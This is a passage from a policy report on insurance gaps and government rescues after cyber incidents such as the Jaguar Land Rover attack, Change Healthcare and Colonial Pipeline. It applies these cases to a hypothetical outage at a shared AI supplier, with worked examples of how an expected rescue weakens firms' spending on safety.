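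Cover for stoppages is weakest when a shared supplier fails. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers and brokers, want insurers to offer much more AI cover, with limits in the billions by 2030. But they advise insurers to exclude risks that are uninsurable for now, such as losses caused by the failure of an upstream AI model provider. If insurers follow that advice, a firm could buy good cover for its own AI mistakes but none for the event most likely to stop it and thousands of other firms at once.

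Standard contracts would let the firm recover little of its loss from the supplier. OpenAI's business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other model providers offer similar terms. If the distributor pays £4,000 a month for its model, it could recover at most £48,000 of a £1 million loss.

### NotPetya, Merck and the meaning of war

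Even a firm with a large insurance policy can face years of argument over whether it covers a loss. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive software, later called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread far beyond Ukraine, and Trout puts the cost to companies worldwide at roughly $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

The American drug company Merck lost the use of about 40,000 computers to malware and put its loss at $1.4 billion. It claimed under its property insurance, which covered damage to data and software. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded loss caused by "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and they argued that the malware was part of a Russian military operation against Ukraine. Merck replied that the exclusion, in its ordinary sense, did not apply to a drug company struck by malware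 in peacetime.

A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge reasoned that insurers had long known about cyberattacks by states and had not changed their wording, so Merck could fairly read the war exclusion as applying only to traditional warfare. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

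Merck could wait six and a half years, but a firm with three weeks of cash would have closed long before the first judgment. Insurers have also changed their policy wording since. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its underwriters that from March 2023 standalone cyber policies must exclude certain state-backed attacks, including those that seriously damage a country's ability to function. The new clauses are clearer than the old ones, but they remove cover for some of the attacks most likely to stop many firms at once. They also make payment depend on who launched an attack, which governments may take months to establish, though this problem does not arise with an ordinary fault at an AI supplier.

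### How large is the protection gap?

People often put the protection gap for large UK cyber incidents at about 90 percent, meaning that insurance paid about a tenth of the loss. This number is hard to trace to a published calculation. The nearest figure with a visible method is Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, which implies a gap of 80 to 90 percent. But that estimate covers large American companies' losses from a faulty update, not British firms' losses from attacks.

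Two of the three best-known UK cyberattacks of 2025 can be used to estimate the uninsured share of losses. *High-profile incidents bring cyber protection gap into focus* (Delaney, 2025) reports that Marks & Spencer had up to £100 million of cover and expected to lose about £300 million of profit. The company recovered the full £100 million (Dyson, 2025), which left about two-thirds of the expected loss uninsured. The Co-op, another retailer, expected to lose about £120 million of profit after a limited insurance recovery. If that recovery was close to zero, about 76 percent of the two retailers' combined expected losses were uninsured.

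The combined gap for all three depends on how one counts Jaguar Land Rover, which three insurance sources told Delaney had not finalised a cyber policy before its attack. If the carmaker itself lost £580 million and recovered nothing, the gap would be 90 percent. It is about 96 percent if one instead uses the £1.9 billion loss that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates cyber incidents, estimated for the whole UK economy. That estimate includes losses at suppliers and dealers, which a Jaguar Land Rover policy would mostly not have covered.

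Global estimates are even less reliable. In his slides, Pool Re's chief executive, Tom Clementi, compares annual cyber losses of more than $900 billion with $6 billion of insurance claims, a gap of over 99 percent, but warns that there is "no definitive figure" for total losses. A large gap shows how much of the loss uninsured parties bore, but not whether they wanted insurance and could not get it.

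### Are fears of uninsurability exaggerated?

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that fears about insuring AI losses will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing liability policies already cover much AI harm without mentioning it, and they expect insurers to add policies that cover it expressly. Cyber insurance also began with small, narrow products and became a thriving business. They want courts to consider each type of AI loss separately, so that trouble insuring one does not cast doubt on the rest.

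The history of cyber insurance partly supports their argument. Insurers excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies, then sold separate cover, and now sell it at a profit. But that took about twenty years, and the 2026 exclusions target the silent cover that the first half of their argument relies on. *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2026) directly disputes that first half, finding that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave organisations exposed to significant AI-specific harms.

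For the distributor, the main limit of Abraham and Sharkey's argument is that it concerns liability. They may well be right that insurers will learn to price bodily injury caused by a robot, or a chatbot's bad advice. But if each loss is considered separately, as they advise, a stoppage caused by a shared supplier stands out as the hardest to insure, because more experience would improve the estimate of the loss without reducing it.

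Cyber insurers still face this difficulty after decades of experience. The Geneva Association says in its work on cyber resilience that uncertainty about total claims from an IT failure that hits many firms at once still limits how much insurers will cover.

### Will insurers not sell, or do firms not buy?

Low take-up of insurance supports the case for a public scheme only if firms want insurance that private insurers will not sell. In ordinary cyber insurance, most of the evidence suggests that firms are choosing not to buy. Dominic Kendal-Ward, the Co-op's general counsel, told MPs that the company had weighed the risk against the strength of its balance sheet, and that its decision not to insure specifically against a cyberattack did not necessarily reflect on the quality of the cover available. Marks & Spencer bought a policy in the same market, and its insurers paid.

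Prices also suggest that insurers were not short of capacity. A shortage should have led to higher prices after the attacks of 2025, but Dyson reports that the attacks did not produce enough claims to push prices up. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three big victims had little or no cover, which partly explains the low claims. Still, reinsurers were openly looking for new customers. Rory Egan of the broker Aon described an "untapped area of the market where people are not buying at all".

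The smallest firms are the least likely to have cyber insurance. In a 2025 survey by the data company GlobalData, reported by Life Insurance International, 63 percent of medium-sized UK firms had it, compared with 26.4 percent of firms with only a few staff and 13.1 percent of sole traders. Firms that do have insurance often have too little. The broker Marsh, which makes its money selling insurance, says in *The quiet crisis in cyber insurance* that 67 percent of its UK clients have limits too low for a loss of the size expected once in a hundred years.

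Part of the shortfall among small firms may still be due to what insurers offer. Daniel Carr of the reinsurer Ariel Re told Delaney that insurers need to design policies for small firms from scratch rather than shrink or reprice the ones they sell to large companies. Price matters too, since a small firm may sensibly decide it cannot afford the premium.

Firms do not buy insurance just because the state backs it. Pool Re has made government-backed terrorism cover available since the 1990s, yet Gray said that only about 5 percent of the small firms that buy commercial property insurance have it. Publicity and modest price cuts made little difference, so Pool Re is now trying to get insurers to include the cover as standard. Public reinsurance pays insurers, so it can help only firms that hold a policy. Insurance Insider's *Why calling for a UK cyber backstop is premature* similarly argues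 that the protection gap must close before a public cyber scheme is possible.

The failure of a shared AI supplier is different because the obstacle is largely a shortage of insurance. Insurers cap cover for such failures, specialists advise excluding them, and some new AI insurance products do not cover firms that merely use another company's model. A firm that wanted £10 million of protection against a month without its main AI supplier might not find a seller at any reasonable price. Nobody has yet measured how many firms have sought such cover and been refused, which a government would need to know before offering it.

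## What have governments done when a cyber incident stopped major firms?

Four weeks after a cyberattack stopped Jaguar Land Rover's factories in 2025, the British government agreed to guarantee a loan of up to £1.5 billion to the carmaker. This is the best-documented rescue of a single firm after a cyber incident, though a year later the firm had not borrowed any of the money. In the United States, the federal government instead responded to one large attack by advancing payments to the victim's customers and to another by relaxing transport rules. Most victims get no public money. Attackers caused all these stoppages, and as of December 2026, no government appears to have rescued a firm because an AI model failed.

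### Jaguar Land Rover shuts down

Attackers struck Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of Britain's largest exporters, on 31 August 2025. JLR responded by shutting down its systems worldwide, and on 2 September it told customers that sales and production were severely disrupted (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). Chambers' *What can businesses learn from the Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack* (2025) reports that a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters announced the attack on Telegram.

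JLR made no cars in September. Its engine and battery plants restarted on 8 October and some Range Rover lines were due to follow that week, but JLR (2026) reported that production returned to normal only by mid-November. Richard Molyneux, the finance chief, put the loss at about 50,000 vehicles, according to Business Today's *Cyberattack impact on Tata Motors PV earnings crosses Rs 3200 crore* (2026). By the end of December, JLR had also spent £260 million dealing with the attack, not counting the profit lost on those vehicles.

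However, JLR was not short of cash in the way the distributor was. JLR's *Interim Report* (2025) shows that £791 million more went out than came in during the three months to 30 September, but JLR spent £828 million in that period on engineering and new equipment, some of which it could presumably have postponed. It ended September with £3.0 billion in cash and £3.7 billion in unused credit lines, including a new £2 billion short-term bridging loan that JLR (2025) says it signed on 22 September. Private lenders had therefore agreed to lend to JLR before any minister approved public support.

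JLR's cash outflow was larger after its factories reopened. From October to December it paid out £1.5 billion more than it received, almost twice the outflow of the previous quarter. A carmaker that restarts production has to pay for parts and wages before it has many cars to sell, and JLR also needed time to ship the new cars around the world. A firm that plans only for the shutdown may therefore underestimate how much it needs to borrow.

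### The official's objection and the minister's direction

JLR asked UK Export Finance, the export credit agency, for an Export Development Guarantee on a loan of up to £1.5 billion for up to five years. The guarantee is a standing product that other exporters use in ordinary times. Ford had obtained one for £1 billion in July 2025.

Tim Reid, the chief executive of UK Export Finance, wrote to the business secretary, Peter Kyle, on 25 September. Reid thought the overall risk of lending to JLR was acceptable and expected the premium to compensate the agency adequately. But he was concerned that the new guarantee would exceed the limits, agreed with the Treasury, on how much UK Export Finance can risk on one borrower. The agency already had money at risk on JLR, and the guarantee would come at what he called "a time of great uncertainty for the firm".

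According to its accounts, JLR owed £1.16 billion at the end of September on two loans that UK Export Finance had backed, and it seems to have borrowed £1 billion of this in the previous three months. Adding £1.5 billion would more than double the total, to £2.66 billion.

Reid could not approve the deal himself. As the agency's accounting officer, he answers personally to Parliament for whether its transactions follow the rules and give value for money. When an accounting officer cannot approve something, he or she may ask the minister for a written direction, which makes the minister responsible for the decision. Reid asked for one only on the ground that the guarantee would breach the terms of the Treasury's consent, and did not argue that it would lose money.

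Kyle gave UK Export Finance his direction the next day. He wrote that JLR employed 34,000 people in Britain and that its supply chain, much of it made up of small firms, employed about 120,000 more. For many of these firms, he wrote, business with JLR was "critical to their survival". The chancellor had consented in principle, and Kyle told the agency to complete its checks and then get the Treasury to confirm its consent to the final terms. The government announced the support on 28 September.

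Parliament received formal notice of the guarantee on 29 October, when it was already in place. Ministers normally give Parliament 14 sitting days' notice before they take on an unusual liability of more than £300,000. In his statement *UK Export Finance Contingent Liability* (2025), the junior business minister Chris McDonald said the case had been too urgent for this, and apologised for an administrative error that had delayed the formal notice. The government had published Reid's and Kyle's letters on 27 October.

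### The terms of the guarantee

The guarantee covers a loan from commercial banks, which JLR must repay over five years. JLR can borrow the money in instalments during the first two years, until about October 2027. UK Government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee* gives only the usual 80 percent ceiling on the share of the risk covered, but Kyle gave more detail in a letter to MPs on 13 October. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025), a summary of the letter on a website that covers Parliament, the banks carry £300 million of the risk, which is 20 percent of the loan. The state could therefore lose at most £1.2 billion on the loan itself, although Kyle's direction mentioned a liability of up to £1.5 billion.

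UK Export Finance charges a premium for the risk and its administrative costs. Kyle told MPs that the guarantee was "neither a grant nor a subsidy" and that JLR was not getting cheap finance. That fairly describes the pricing rules, but the agency sets the price from its own estimate of the risk, and Reid's letter shows that an official who followed the normal limits would have refused a loan of that size. At least part of the help to JLR was therefore the size of the loan, which the premium does not measure.

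The guarantee did not require JLR to pass any money to its suppliers, even though their survival was Kyle's main reason for giving it. McDonald (2025), in *Jaguar Land Rover*, told Parliament only that the loan would help JLR to keep operating and to direct money to suppliers "as appropriate". Kyle told MPs that UK Export Finance did not know the supply chain well enough to tell the company where the money should go. He had also considered helping the suppliers directly, but that would have meant lengthy checks on each one, and many of the smaller firms might have failed the agency's credit tests.

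In a second letter, on 7 November, Kyle said that whether and when to borrow was "wholly at JLR's discretion". Beyond the Vote notes that he promised to monitor the effect on JLR's suppliers but described no specific way to make sure that help reached firms that sell to those suppliers and have no contract with JLR.

The direction and McDonald's two statements to Parliament also contain no requirement that JLR improve its security or buy insurance. The banks may have set their own conditions. JLR's interim report says that its loans backed by UK Export Finance require it to hold at least £1 billion in cash and unused credit at the end of each quarter, which protects the lenders but has nothing to do with cyberattacks. Commentators still disagree about whether the government should have given the guarantee, and on what terms.

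### What reached the suppliers

JLR eventually helped its suppliers with private money. Early in the shutdown it lost its automated payment system and paid old invoices by hand until the system returned in early October. On 7 October it announced an early-payment scheme to support suppliers' cash flow, "using the strength of our balance sheet" (JLR, 2025).

JLR usually pays suppliers 60 days after receiving an invoice. Under the new scheme, a bank would pay a qualifying supplier most of the price shortly after JLR placed the order, and the rest when the invoice arrived. On a £100,000 order, a supplier might get £80,000 and then £20,000, up to 120 days sooner than usual. JLR covered the financing costs during the restart. The £500 million facility was available first to the suppliers JLR needed most to resume production.

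The scheme was generous to suppliers with orders, but JLR had placed few orders in September. A supplier that ran out of cash in the fourth week of the shutdown would have closed before the scheme began. The loan guarantee the government announced on 28 September would not have saved it either, since JLR did not have the loan until October.

In October 2025, the Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack cost the whole UK economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The centre thought the attack had affected more than 5,000 organisations and that JLR would bear over half of the loss. *JLR's Q2 results reveal recovery from costly cyber attack continues* (Hodgson, 2026) and some other news reports give the £1.9 billion as JLR's own cost, which overstates it. The damage also showed up in the national accounts, where the Office for National Statistics reported that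 motor vehicle output fell 28.6 percent in September 2025, reducing that month's GDP by 0.17 percent.

In March 2026 an MP asked how much of the guarantee had reached the wider supply chain. McDonald (2026), in *Jaguar Land Rover*, replied that JLR was best placed to understand its suppliers' needs, and gave no figure. The amount was almost certainly zero, because JLR's accounts show the loan as undrawn before and after that date.

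### What can an unused guarantee do?

JLR had not drawn the loan at the end of December 2025, March 2026 or June 2026, according to its results, and Hodgson reports that this was still so on 30 September 2026. Without the loan, the company would still have had plenty of liquidity, meaning cash plus available but unused credit lines.

| Date | Cash | Total liquidity | Liquidity without the guaranteed loan |
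|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | £3.0bn | £6.6bn | £6.6bn (loan not yet signed) |
| 31 December 2025 | £1.9bn | £6.6bn | £5.1bn |
| 31 March 2026 | £2.8bn | £6.9bn | £5.4bn |
| 30 June 2026 | £1.7bn | £5.9bn | £4.4bn |
| 30 September 2026 | £1.8bn | £6.0bn | £4.5bn |

A loan can help a firm that never draws it. Suppliers that fear a customer will fail may demand cash on delivery, and if enough of them do, they can cause the failure. A large guaranteed credit line gives them less reason to do this. It also lets the firm spend its own cash more confidently. JLR kept to its plan to invest £18 billion over five years while its cash fell by more than a third in the last three months of 2025.

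The guarantee also made it easier for JLR's directors to sign the company's accounts, because they had to judge whether it could pay its debts for at least the next 12 months. In November 2025, £0.9 billion of debt was due within that period. The directors' forecast included the funding JLR had secured in October, part of which was the guaranteed loan. They also tested how far sales would have to fall before the company broke its £1 billion minimum, and thought such a fall implausible.

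It is much harder to show that the guarantee changed what lenders or suppliers did. Banks had signed the £2 billion bridging loan three days before Reid wrote his letter. By June 2026 JLR was arranging another £2 billion five-year bank loan at an expected rate of about 5.28 percent, or 1.55 percentage points above the benchmark for sterling loans, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Motors owned JLR taps bank loan to refinance 2 bn debt*. Banks that lend at that rate do not expect the borrower to fail. The guarantee may have reassured them, or JLR may never have needed it. The banks that lent in September 2025 may also have expected the government to step in, since it was in daily contact with the company.

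The guarantee has so far cost taxpayers no cash. But while the offer stands, UK Export Finance has up to £1.2 billion committed to a carmaker that may never use it. That could reduce the support available to other exporters.

### Did JLR have cyber insurance?

JLR probably had no cyber policy in force, as Delaney's insurance sources indicated, but it has not confirmed this. It declined to comment when Insurance Times (2025) asked about a report that it had failed to complete a policy arranged by the broker Lockton. A source told the Financial Times that talks with Lockton were still going on at the time of the attack, according to TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover facing costs of "millions per week" following cyberattack* (2025). The law firm Ropes & Gray states in *Insure or secure* that JLR had no cyber insurance, while Dyson says only that it "reportedly" had none. These accounts may all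 come from the same few people.

JLR's interim report is consistent with them. It records £196 million of costs from the attack in the three months to September 2025, and its breakdown of other income lists no insurance payment. This is weak evidence by itself, since insurers often take more than a month to pay a large claim.

If the reports are right, a firm that had not bought insurance received a public guarantee, while Marks & Spencer relied on the insurance it had bought. Other firms could conclude that they don't need insurance. But being uninsured was not enough to secure public help, since the Co-op had little or no insurance and received no rescue.

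### Change Healthcare: paying the customers

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare resembles an AI supplier's failure more closely than the JLR case does, because the firms that ran short of money were customers of the company that was attacked. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of Change's parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that on 12 February the attackers used stolen credentials to log in to a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. Nine days later they encrypted Change's systems, and UnitedHealth disconnected those systems to stop the attack from spreading. UnitedHealth also paid a $22 million ransom.

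The American Hospital Association surveyed almost 1,000 hospitals in March, and 94 percent reported financial damage from the attack. Small practices had fewer financial resources. In an American Medical Association survey, 55 percent of responding practices said their owners had used personal money to cover expenses.

CMS, the Medicare agency, began offering advance payments on 9 March, 17 days after the shutdown. A provider could receive up to 30 days' worth of its usual Medicare payments, based on what CMS had paid it from August to October 2023. For example, a clinic that had received $300,000 in those three months could get up to $100,000. CMS then kept the provider's new Medicare payments for up to 90 days until it had recovered the advance, and demanded any remainder after that.

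Applicants had to state that the attack had disrupted their claims and that they could not get enough money elsewhere. Firms in bankruptcy or under investigation for fraud were ineligible. By the time the scheme closed in July, about 4,200 hospitals and similar institutions had received $2.55 billion, an average of about $600,000. Another $717 million went to about 4,700 doctors and other suppliers, an average of about $150,000. CMS had recovered nearly all of the money by mid-June.

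UnitedHealth lent much more than the government did. From 1 March it offered providers loans without interest or fees, and it had lent about $9 billion by October 2024. The hospital association criticized the first version of the contract, which let the company take its money back without warning. UnitedHealth later gave borrowers 45 business days to repay, starting when it told them their payments were back to normal.

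Providers had repaid about $3.2 billion of this by mid-October 2024, or a little over a third. Repayment was slower than for Medicare's advances because CMS took its money automatically from providers' next bills, while UnitedHealth deliberately waited. Many of the same hospitals and doctors had borrowed from both, so the gap does not mean that UnitedHealth's borrowers were less reliable. In April 2025, doctors told CNBC that the company was now demanding repayment and threatening to withhold money that its insurance arm owed them.

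The state and UnitedHealth, which owns the country's largest health insurer, could lend to the firms in trouble because both regularly pay them. They knew how much to lend and could collect it by holding back later payments. An AI supplier collects money from its customers, so it has no such payments to hold back. It could still choose to lend to them, but it would know less about their finances than an insurer knows about a hospital's.

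### Colonial Pipeline: changing the rules

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 criminals encrypted some of its office computers, and the company shut the whole pipeline as a precaution. By the time it restarted on 12 May, drivers had been queuing for petrol and thousands of filling stations had run out.

The federal government gave the company no money but tried to get fuel to the region by other routes, mainly by suspending rules. The Department of Transportation relaxed limits on working hours for tanker drivers in 17 states and Washington, DC. The Environmental Protection Agency temporarily allowed filling stations in affected areas to sell petrol that clean-air rules would normally have barred. The Department of Homeland Security issued a waiver that let foreign ships carry fuel between American ports, a trade the law usually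 reserves for American ships.

Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it from the criminals' account. The recovery was law enforcement rather than a rescue, but it had some of the same financial effect on the company.

Within three weeks, the government also ordered the most important pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, and in July it added specific security measures. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed to fine Colonial almost $1 million. It alleged that the company had not planned properly for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand, and that this had made the national disruption worse. An AI-dependent firm has a similar weakness if its staff no longer know how to do the work themselves.

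Relaxing rules is quick and costs governments little, but it helps only where someone else can supply the missing service and a rule prevents them. Tankers could replace part of a pipeline's deliveries. If an AI outage stopped banks from checking customers' identities, a regulator could allow a slower manual check or extend a deadline. A regulator could do little for the food distributor, because its rivals need no permission to deliver to its customers.

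### The firms that got nothing

Cyberattacks knocked out systems at Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in April 2025, a few months before the attack on JLR. Marks & Spencer took no online orders for more than six weeks. The Co-op lost £206 million in sales, and the attackers stole the personal data of 6.5 million members, according to Stewarts' *The Policyholder Review* (2026). The Co-op had little or no cyber insurance, so it bore nearly all of the loss itself.

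The government offered neither Marks & Spencer nor the Co-op a loan or guarantee, and there is no public sign that either asked for one. Both could absorb the damage. Marks & Spencer's expected loss was about a third of its previous year's profit, which was more than £870 million. Both kept their shops open, although some Co-op shelves were empty for days.

The retail attacks also did less harm to suppliers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre put the combined cost of the two attacks at between £270 million and £440 million, less than a quarter of its estimate for JLR. When a shopper cannot buy milk at the Co-op, another shop sells it and the dairy loses little, whereas a firm that makes sunroofs for a Range Rover cannot sell them to anyone else. This probably explains more of the difference in treatment than the retailers' insurance does, and it fits the reasons Kyle gave.

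The British government did not step in to help KNP Logistics, a much smaller firm, after a ransomware attack in June 2023. The haulage group, whose best-known business, Knights of Old, dated from 1865, had cyber insurance, but the attackers had locked its financial records. The administrators who took over in September said this had damaged the group's finances and made it harder to find new investment or loans. About 700 people lost their jobs.

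KNP is an example of the bank's problem in the distributor's case. A lender wants to know what a firm earns and owes, and an attack can destroy the records that show this. KNP had also been struggling before the attack, so a guaranteed loan might only have delayed its closure. Still, JLR got a guarantee even though it had billions in cash and credit, while KNP could not borrow and got none.

### How far do these cases apply to an AI failure?

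Governments have not yet had to decide whether to rescue a firm after an AI failure, largely because AI outages have lasted only hours. They would face that decision if an outage lasted weeks, or if a supplier closed and its customers could not replace it. The cyber cases are a reasonable guide to how, and how slowly, a government might respond.

A small firm's first difficulty would be getting help in time. The British government took 28 days to announce help for JLR, and JLR could draw on the money only in October. Medicare, which already had a system for advance payments, took 17 days to open its scheme. The distributor runs out of cash after 21 days, so it would have closed before the British announcement but might just have survived until Medicare's scheme opened.

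It would also be ineligible for both kinds of help, because it does not export, its £300,000 loan is far below the £25 million minimum for the export guarantee, and the state buys nothing from it. Its main hope would be the Growth Guarantee Scheme, but banks have to assess each borrower separately, which would be slow if thousands of firms applied in the same week.

The limits that worried Reid would not guard against the main danger either, because they restrict how much UK Export Finance can stake on any one company. If the state instead guaranteed 1,000 loans of £1.5 million each, no single loan would look large. But if all the borrowers relied on the same AI supplier, a long failure could cause many of them to default together, and the state would be exposed to nearly the same risk as with one £1.5 billion loan.

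The British attacks of 2025 also renewed interest in a public reinsurer for cyber losses. It would set the terms of help before the next incident, whereas governments so far have mostly set them afterwards.

| Case | Who was helped | With what | On what conditions | What was repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | The carmaker | State guarantee of 80 percent of a £1.5bn bank loan | Premium to the state and repayment over five years; no duty to pass money to suppliers | Nothing to repay: JLR had not drawn the loan by 30 September 2026 |
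| Change Healthcare, 2024: Medicare | Hospitals, doctors and other providers | Advance payments of more than $3.2bn | Proof of disruption and lack of other funds; recovery from new bills over 90 days | Over 96 percent by mid-June 2024 |
| Change Healthcare, 2024: UnitedHealth (private) | Hospitals, doctors and other providers | Loans of about $9bn without interest or fees | Repayment within 45 business days of notice | About $3.2bn by mid-October 2024 |
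| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel suppliers and drivers in the affected states | Temporary waivers of transport and fuel rules; no money | Limits on time, area and type of fuel | Nothing to repay |
| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | Nobody | No public help; £100m from its own insurers | None | Nothing to repay |
| Co-op, 2025 | Nobody | No public help; little or no insurance | None | Nothing to repay |
| KNP Logistics, 2023 | Nobody | No public help; the firm closed | None | Nothing to repay |

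## Why might an expected rescue reduce spending on safety?

A firm that saw the reportedly uninsured Jaguar Land Rover get a state guarantee might ask whether its own precautions are worth the money. That depends on how much of a loss the firm expects to bear, so expecting a rescue could lead it to spend less on them.

### A parcel company's choice

A hypothetical parcel company relies on an outside AI model to sort and route its deliveries. A long stoppage would cost it £100 million, and the chance of one is 5 percent a year. For £2 million a year, the company can reserve capacity with a second AI supplier and practise switching to it, which cuts the chance to 2 percent. Its average yearly loss then falls from £5 million to £2 million. The backup saves £3 million and costs £2 million, so the company buys it. (The example assumes that the company cares only about average costs. A more cautious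 company would value the backup more highly.)

Now suppose the company is sure the government would pay 40 percent of the loss. A stoppage would then cost the company £60 million, and 3 percent of that is £1.8 million. The backup no longer pays for itself, so the company cancels it.

Cancelling leaves the company £200,000 a year better off, but it raises the average yearly cost of the rescue from £0.8 million to £2 million, so taxpayers lose £1.2 million a year. The net loss is £1 million a year.

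If a rescue covers a share s of the loss, the backup saves the company £3 million × (1 − s). The company keeps the backup only while that saving exceeds the £2 million cost, so it cancels once s is more than one third. If the backup cost less but had the same effect, the rescue could cover a larger share before the company cancelled.

| Yearly cost of the backup | Net gain with no rescue | Share of the loss a rescue must cover before the company cancels |
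|---|---|---|
| £0.5m | £2.5m | 83 percent |
| £1m | £2m | 67 percent |
| £2m | £1m | 33 percent |
| £2.9m | £0.1m | 3 percent |

Even a small expected rescue can therefore lead a firm to drop precautions that barely pay for themselves, though only a very large one would make it drop the most worthwhile. Most firms can also choose how much to spend on precautions, not just whether to buy a backup. If the parcel company expects no rescue, it should keep adding precautions until another £1 million would cut the yearly chance of a stoppage by less than 1 percentage point. If it expects the state to cover 40 percent of the loss, it will stop sooner, when another £1 million would cut that chance by less than about 1.7 points.

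A possible rescue can reduce the company's spending on safety even if the company isn't certain of getting it. If the government would cover 80 percent of the loss but might refuse to help, the average share covered is 80 percent multiplied by the chance of help, which exceeds one third when that chance is above about 42 percent. The company acts on its own estimate of the chance, so a government that never intends to help can still weaken precautions if firms misjudge it. A small firm will usually estimate a much lower chance. KNP Logistics got no public help, so the food distributor could reasonably expect none if it failed alone.

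### Owners who cannot lose the whole amount

Some firms underinvest in safety even when nobody expects a rescue. Suppose the parcel company's owners have only £60 million at stake. If a stoppage costs £100 million, the company goes bankrupt and its lenders, landlord and unpaid suppliers lose the other £40 million. The backup again saves the owners only £1.8 million a year, so they don't buy it.

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it doesn't have enough assets to pay in full what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and so treats the accident as if it would cost only $30,000. In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care, and care then increases with wealth. The paper is about harm to others, but limited liability produces the same result when a firm's own losses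 fall on its creditors.

The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out a small effect in the other direction. If a company goes bankrupt, it would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway. For the parcel company, this lowers the true cost of the backup by 2 percent of £2 million, or £40,000, which is too little to change the decision. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the effect matters less the rarer the accident.

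Such a company also has less reason to insure. A fair premium for full cover would be £5 million a year without the backup, and £2 million of that would pay for losses the owners would never bear. An expected rescue weakens demand for insurance in the same way, because the firm thinks it will get part of the protection for free.

If the owners can already walk away from £40 million of the loss, a rescue that pays only that £40 million to creditors does not change what the owners stand to lose. It can still make the company less careful by changing how lenders behave. Lenders who expected to bear the £40 million would want about £2 million a year in extra interest if the company had no backup and about £0.8 million if it had one. That £1.2 million saving, added to the owners' own £1.8 million, makes the backup worth £3 million again. Lenders who expect the state to repay them have no reason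 to offer the discount or ask about backups.

### A loan that removes part of the loss

The 40 percent rescue moves part of the loss from the company to taxpayers, whereas a loan guarantee can prevent part of the loss. Suppose £30 million of the £100 million loss arises only because the parcel company runs out of cash, sells vans at half their value and loses contracts when it cannot pay its drivers. A bridging loan would prevent this, but no bank will lend during the stoppage. The state therefore guarantees the loan, charging a fee that fully covers its risk, and the company repays it.

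The company still bears the other £70 million. The backup saves it 3 percent of that, or £2.1 million, so it keeps paying for the backup.

The company has less incentive than before, and a backup costing £2.5 million would no longer be worth buying. In this case the company would be right not to buy it, because the £30 million loss has disappeared rather than moved to someone else, so the backup is worth only £2.1 million to society as a whole.

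Whether the guarantee reduces spending on safety depends on the fee. If the state undercharges, the company receives a subsidy whenever it has a stoppage, and a subsidy of more than about £3.3 million is enough to make it cancel the £2 million backup. The fee on a large loan to a firm in trouble can easily be too low by that much, because nobody knows when the firm's systems will be working again. The calculation also assumes that the firm repays. If it is insolvent and defaults, the guarantee works like a grant to its creditors.

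### Charging for the promise

A government could also charge in advance for a promise to cover 40 percent of the loss. If it charges the parcel company a flat £2 million a year, taxpayers break even on average, but the company still cancels the backup because the fee is the same either way. If the fee is £2 million without a backup and £0.8 million with one, the backup saves the company £1.8 million in losses and £1.2 million in fees, so the company pays for it. In this example, the state does not need to estimate the risk accurately, because any discount above £200,000 is enough to make the backup worth buying.

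However, the insurer does need to know whether the backup exists and works. In Shavell's model, fully insured parties still take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe that care and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot, they buy less than full cover and generally take too little care. Similarly, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they cannot.

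An official could read the parcel company's contract with its second supplier in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to tell whether staff could still route parcels by hand. Shavell describes insurers having similar trouble telling how well a nuclear plant trains its operators.

Governments have often charged crude fees for backstops. Under the American scheme for nuclear accidents, the government charged each plant a fixed amount per unit of maximum power output. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that this fee cannot have given operators any reason to be careful beyond limiting the size of the plant. For companies that develop AI, he suggests basing the fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves, who would be paid in a way that rewards honest answers. Setting fees for firms that only use AI would be easier, since their precautions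 are more ordinary, but there would be far more firms to check.

Alternatively, the government could make precautions a condition of help. If the parcel company had the backup, it would pay £2 million for it and lose an average of £1.2 million a year, a total of £3.2 million. Without the backup, it would get no help and lose £5 million. This is a stronger incentive than the fee, for a reason Shavell identifies in negligence law: taking proper care frees a party from liability altogether, instead of only making an accident less likely. But it works only if the company believes the government would let it fail.

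### Why a promise to refuse is hard to keep

Suppose the parcel company's closure would also cost its subcontractors and other suppliers £50 million. The company ignores this loss, whether or not it expects a rescue. The backup is worth £4.5 million a year to the company and its suppliers together, but the company would pay no more than £3 million for it. Because the company already ignores its suppliers' losses, help paid directly to the suppliers would not weaken its incentive to buy the backup, though it might make the suppliers less careful about depending on one customer.

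Suppose that £40 million of public money would keep the company open and save the suppliers' £50 million. After a stoppage, a rescue is the cheaper choice. But the company can foresee this, so it cancels its backup, and rescues cost taxpayers an average of £2 million a year (5 percent of £40 million). If the company had believed a promise to refuse help, it would have kept the backup, and the suppliers would have lost an average of £1 million a year (2 percent of £50 million). The public as a whole would be better off if the government could bind itself to refuse, although the government would regret the promise after any stoppage.

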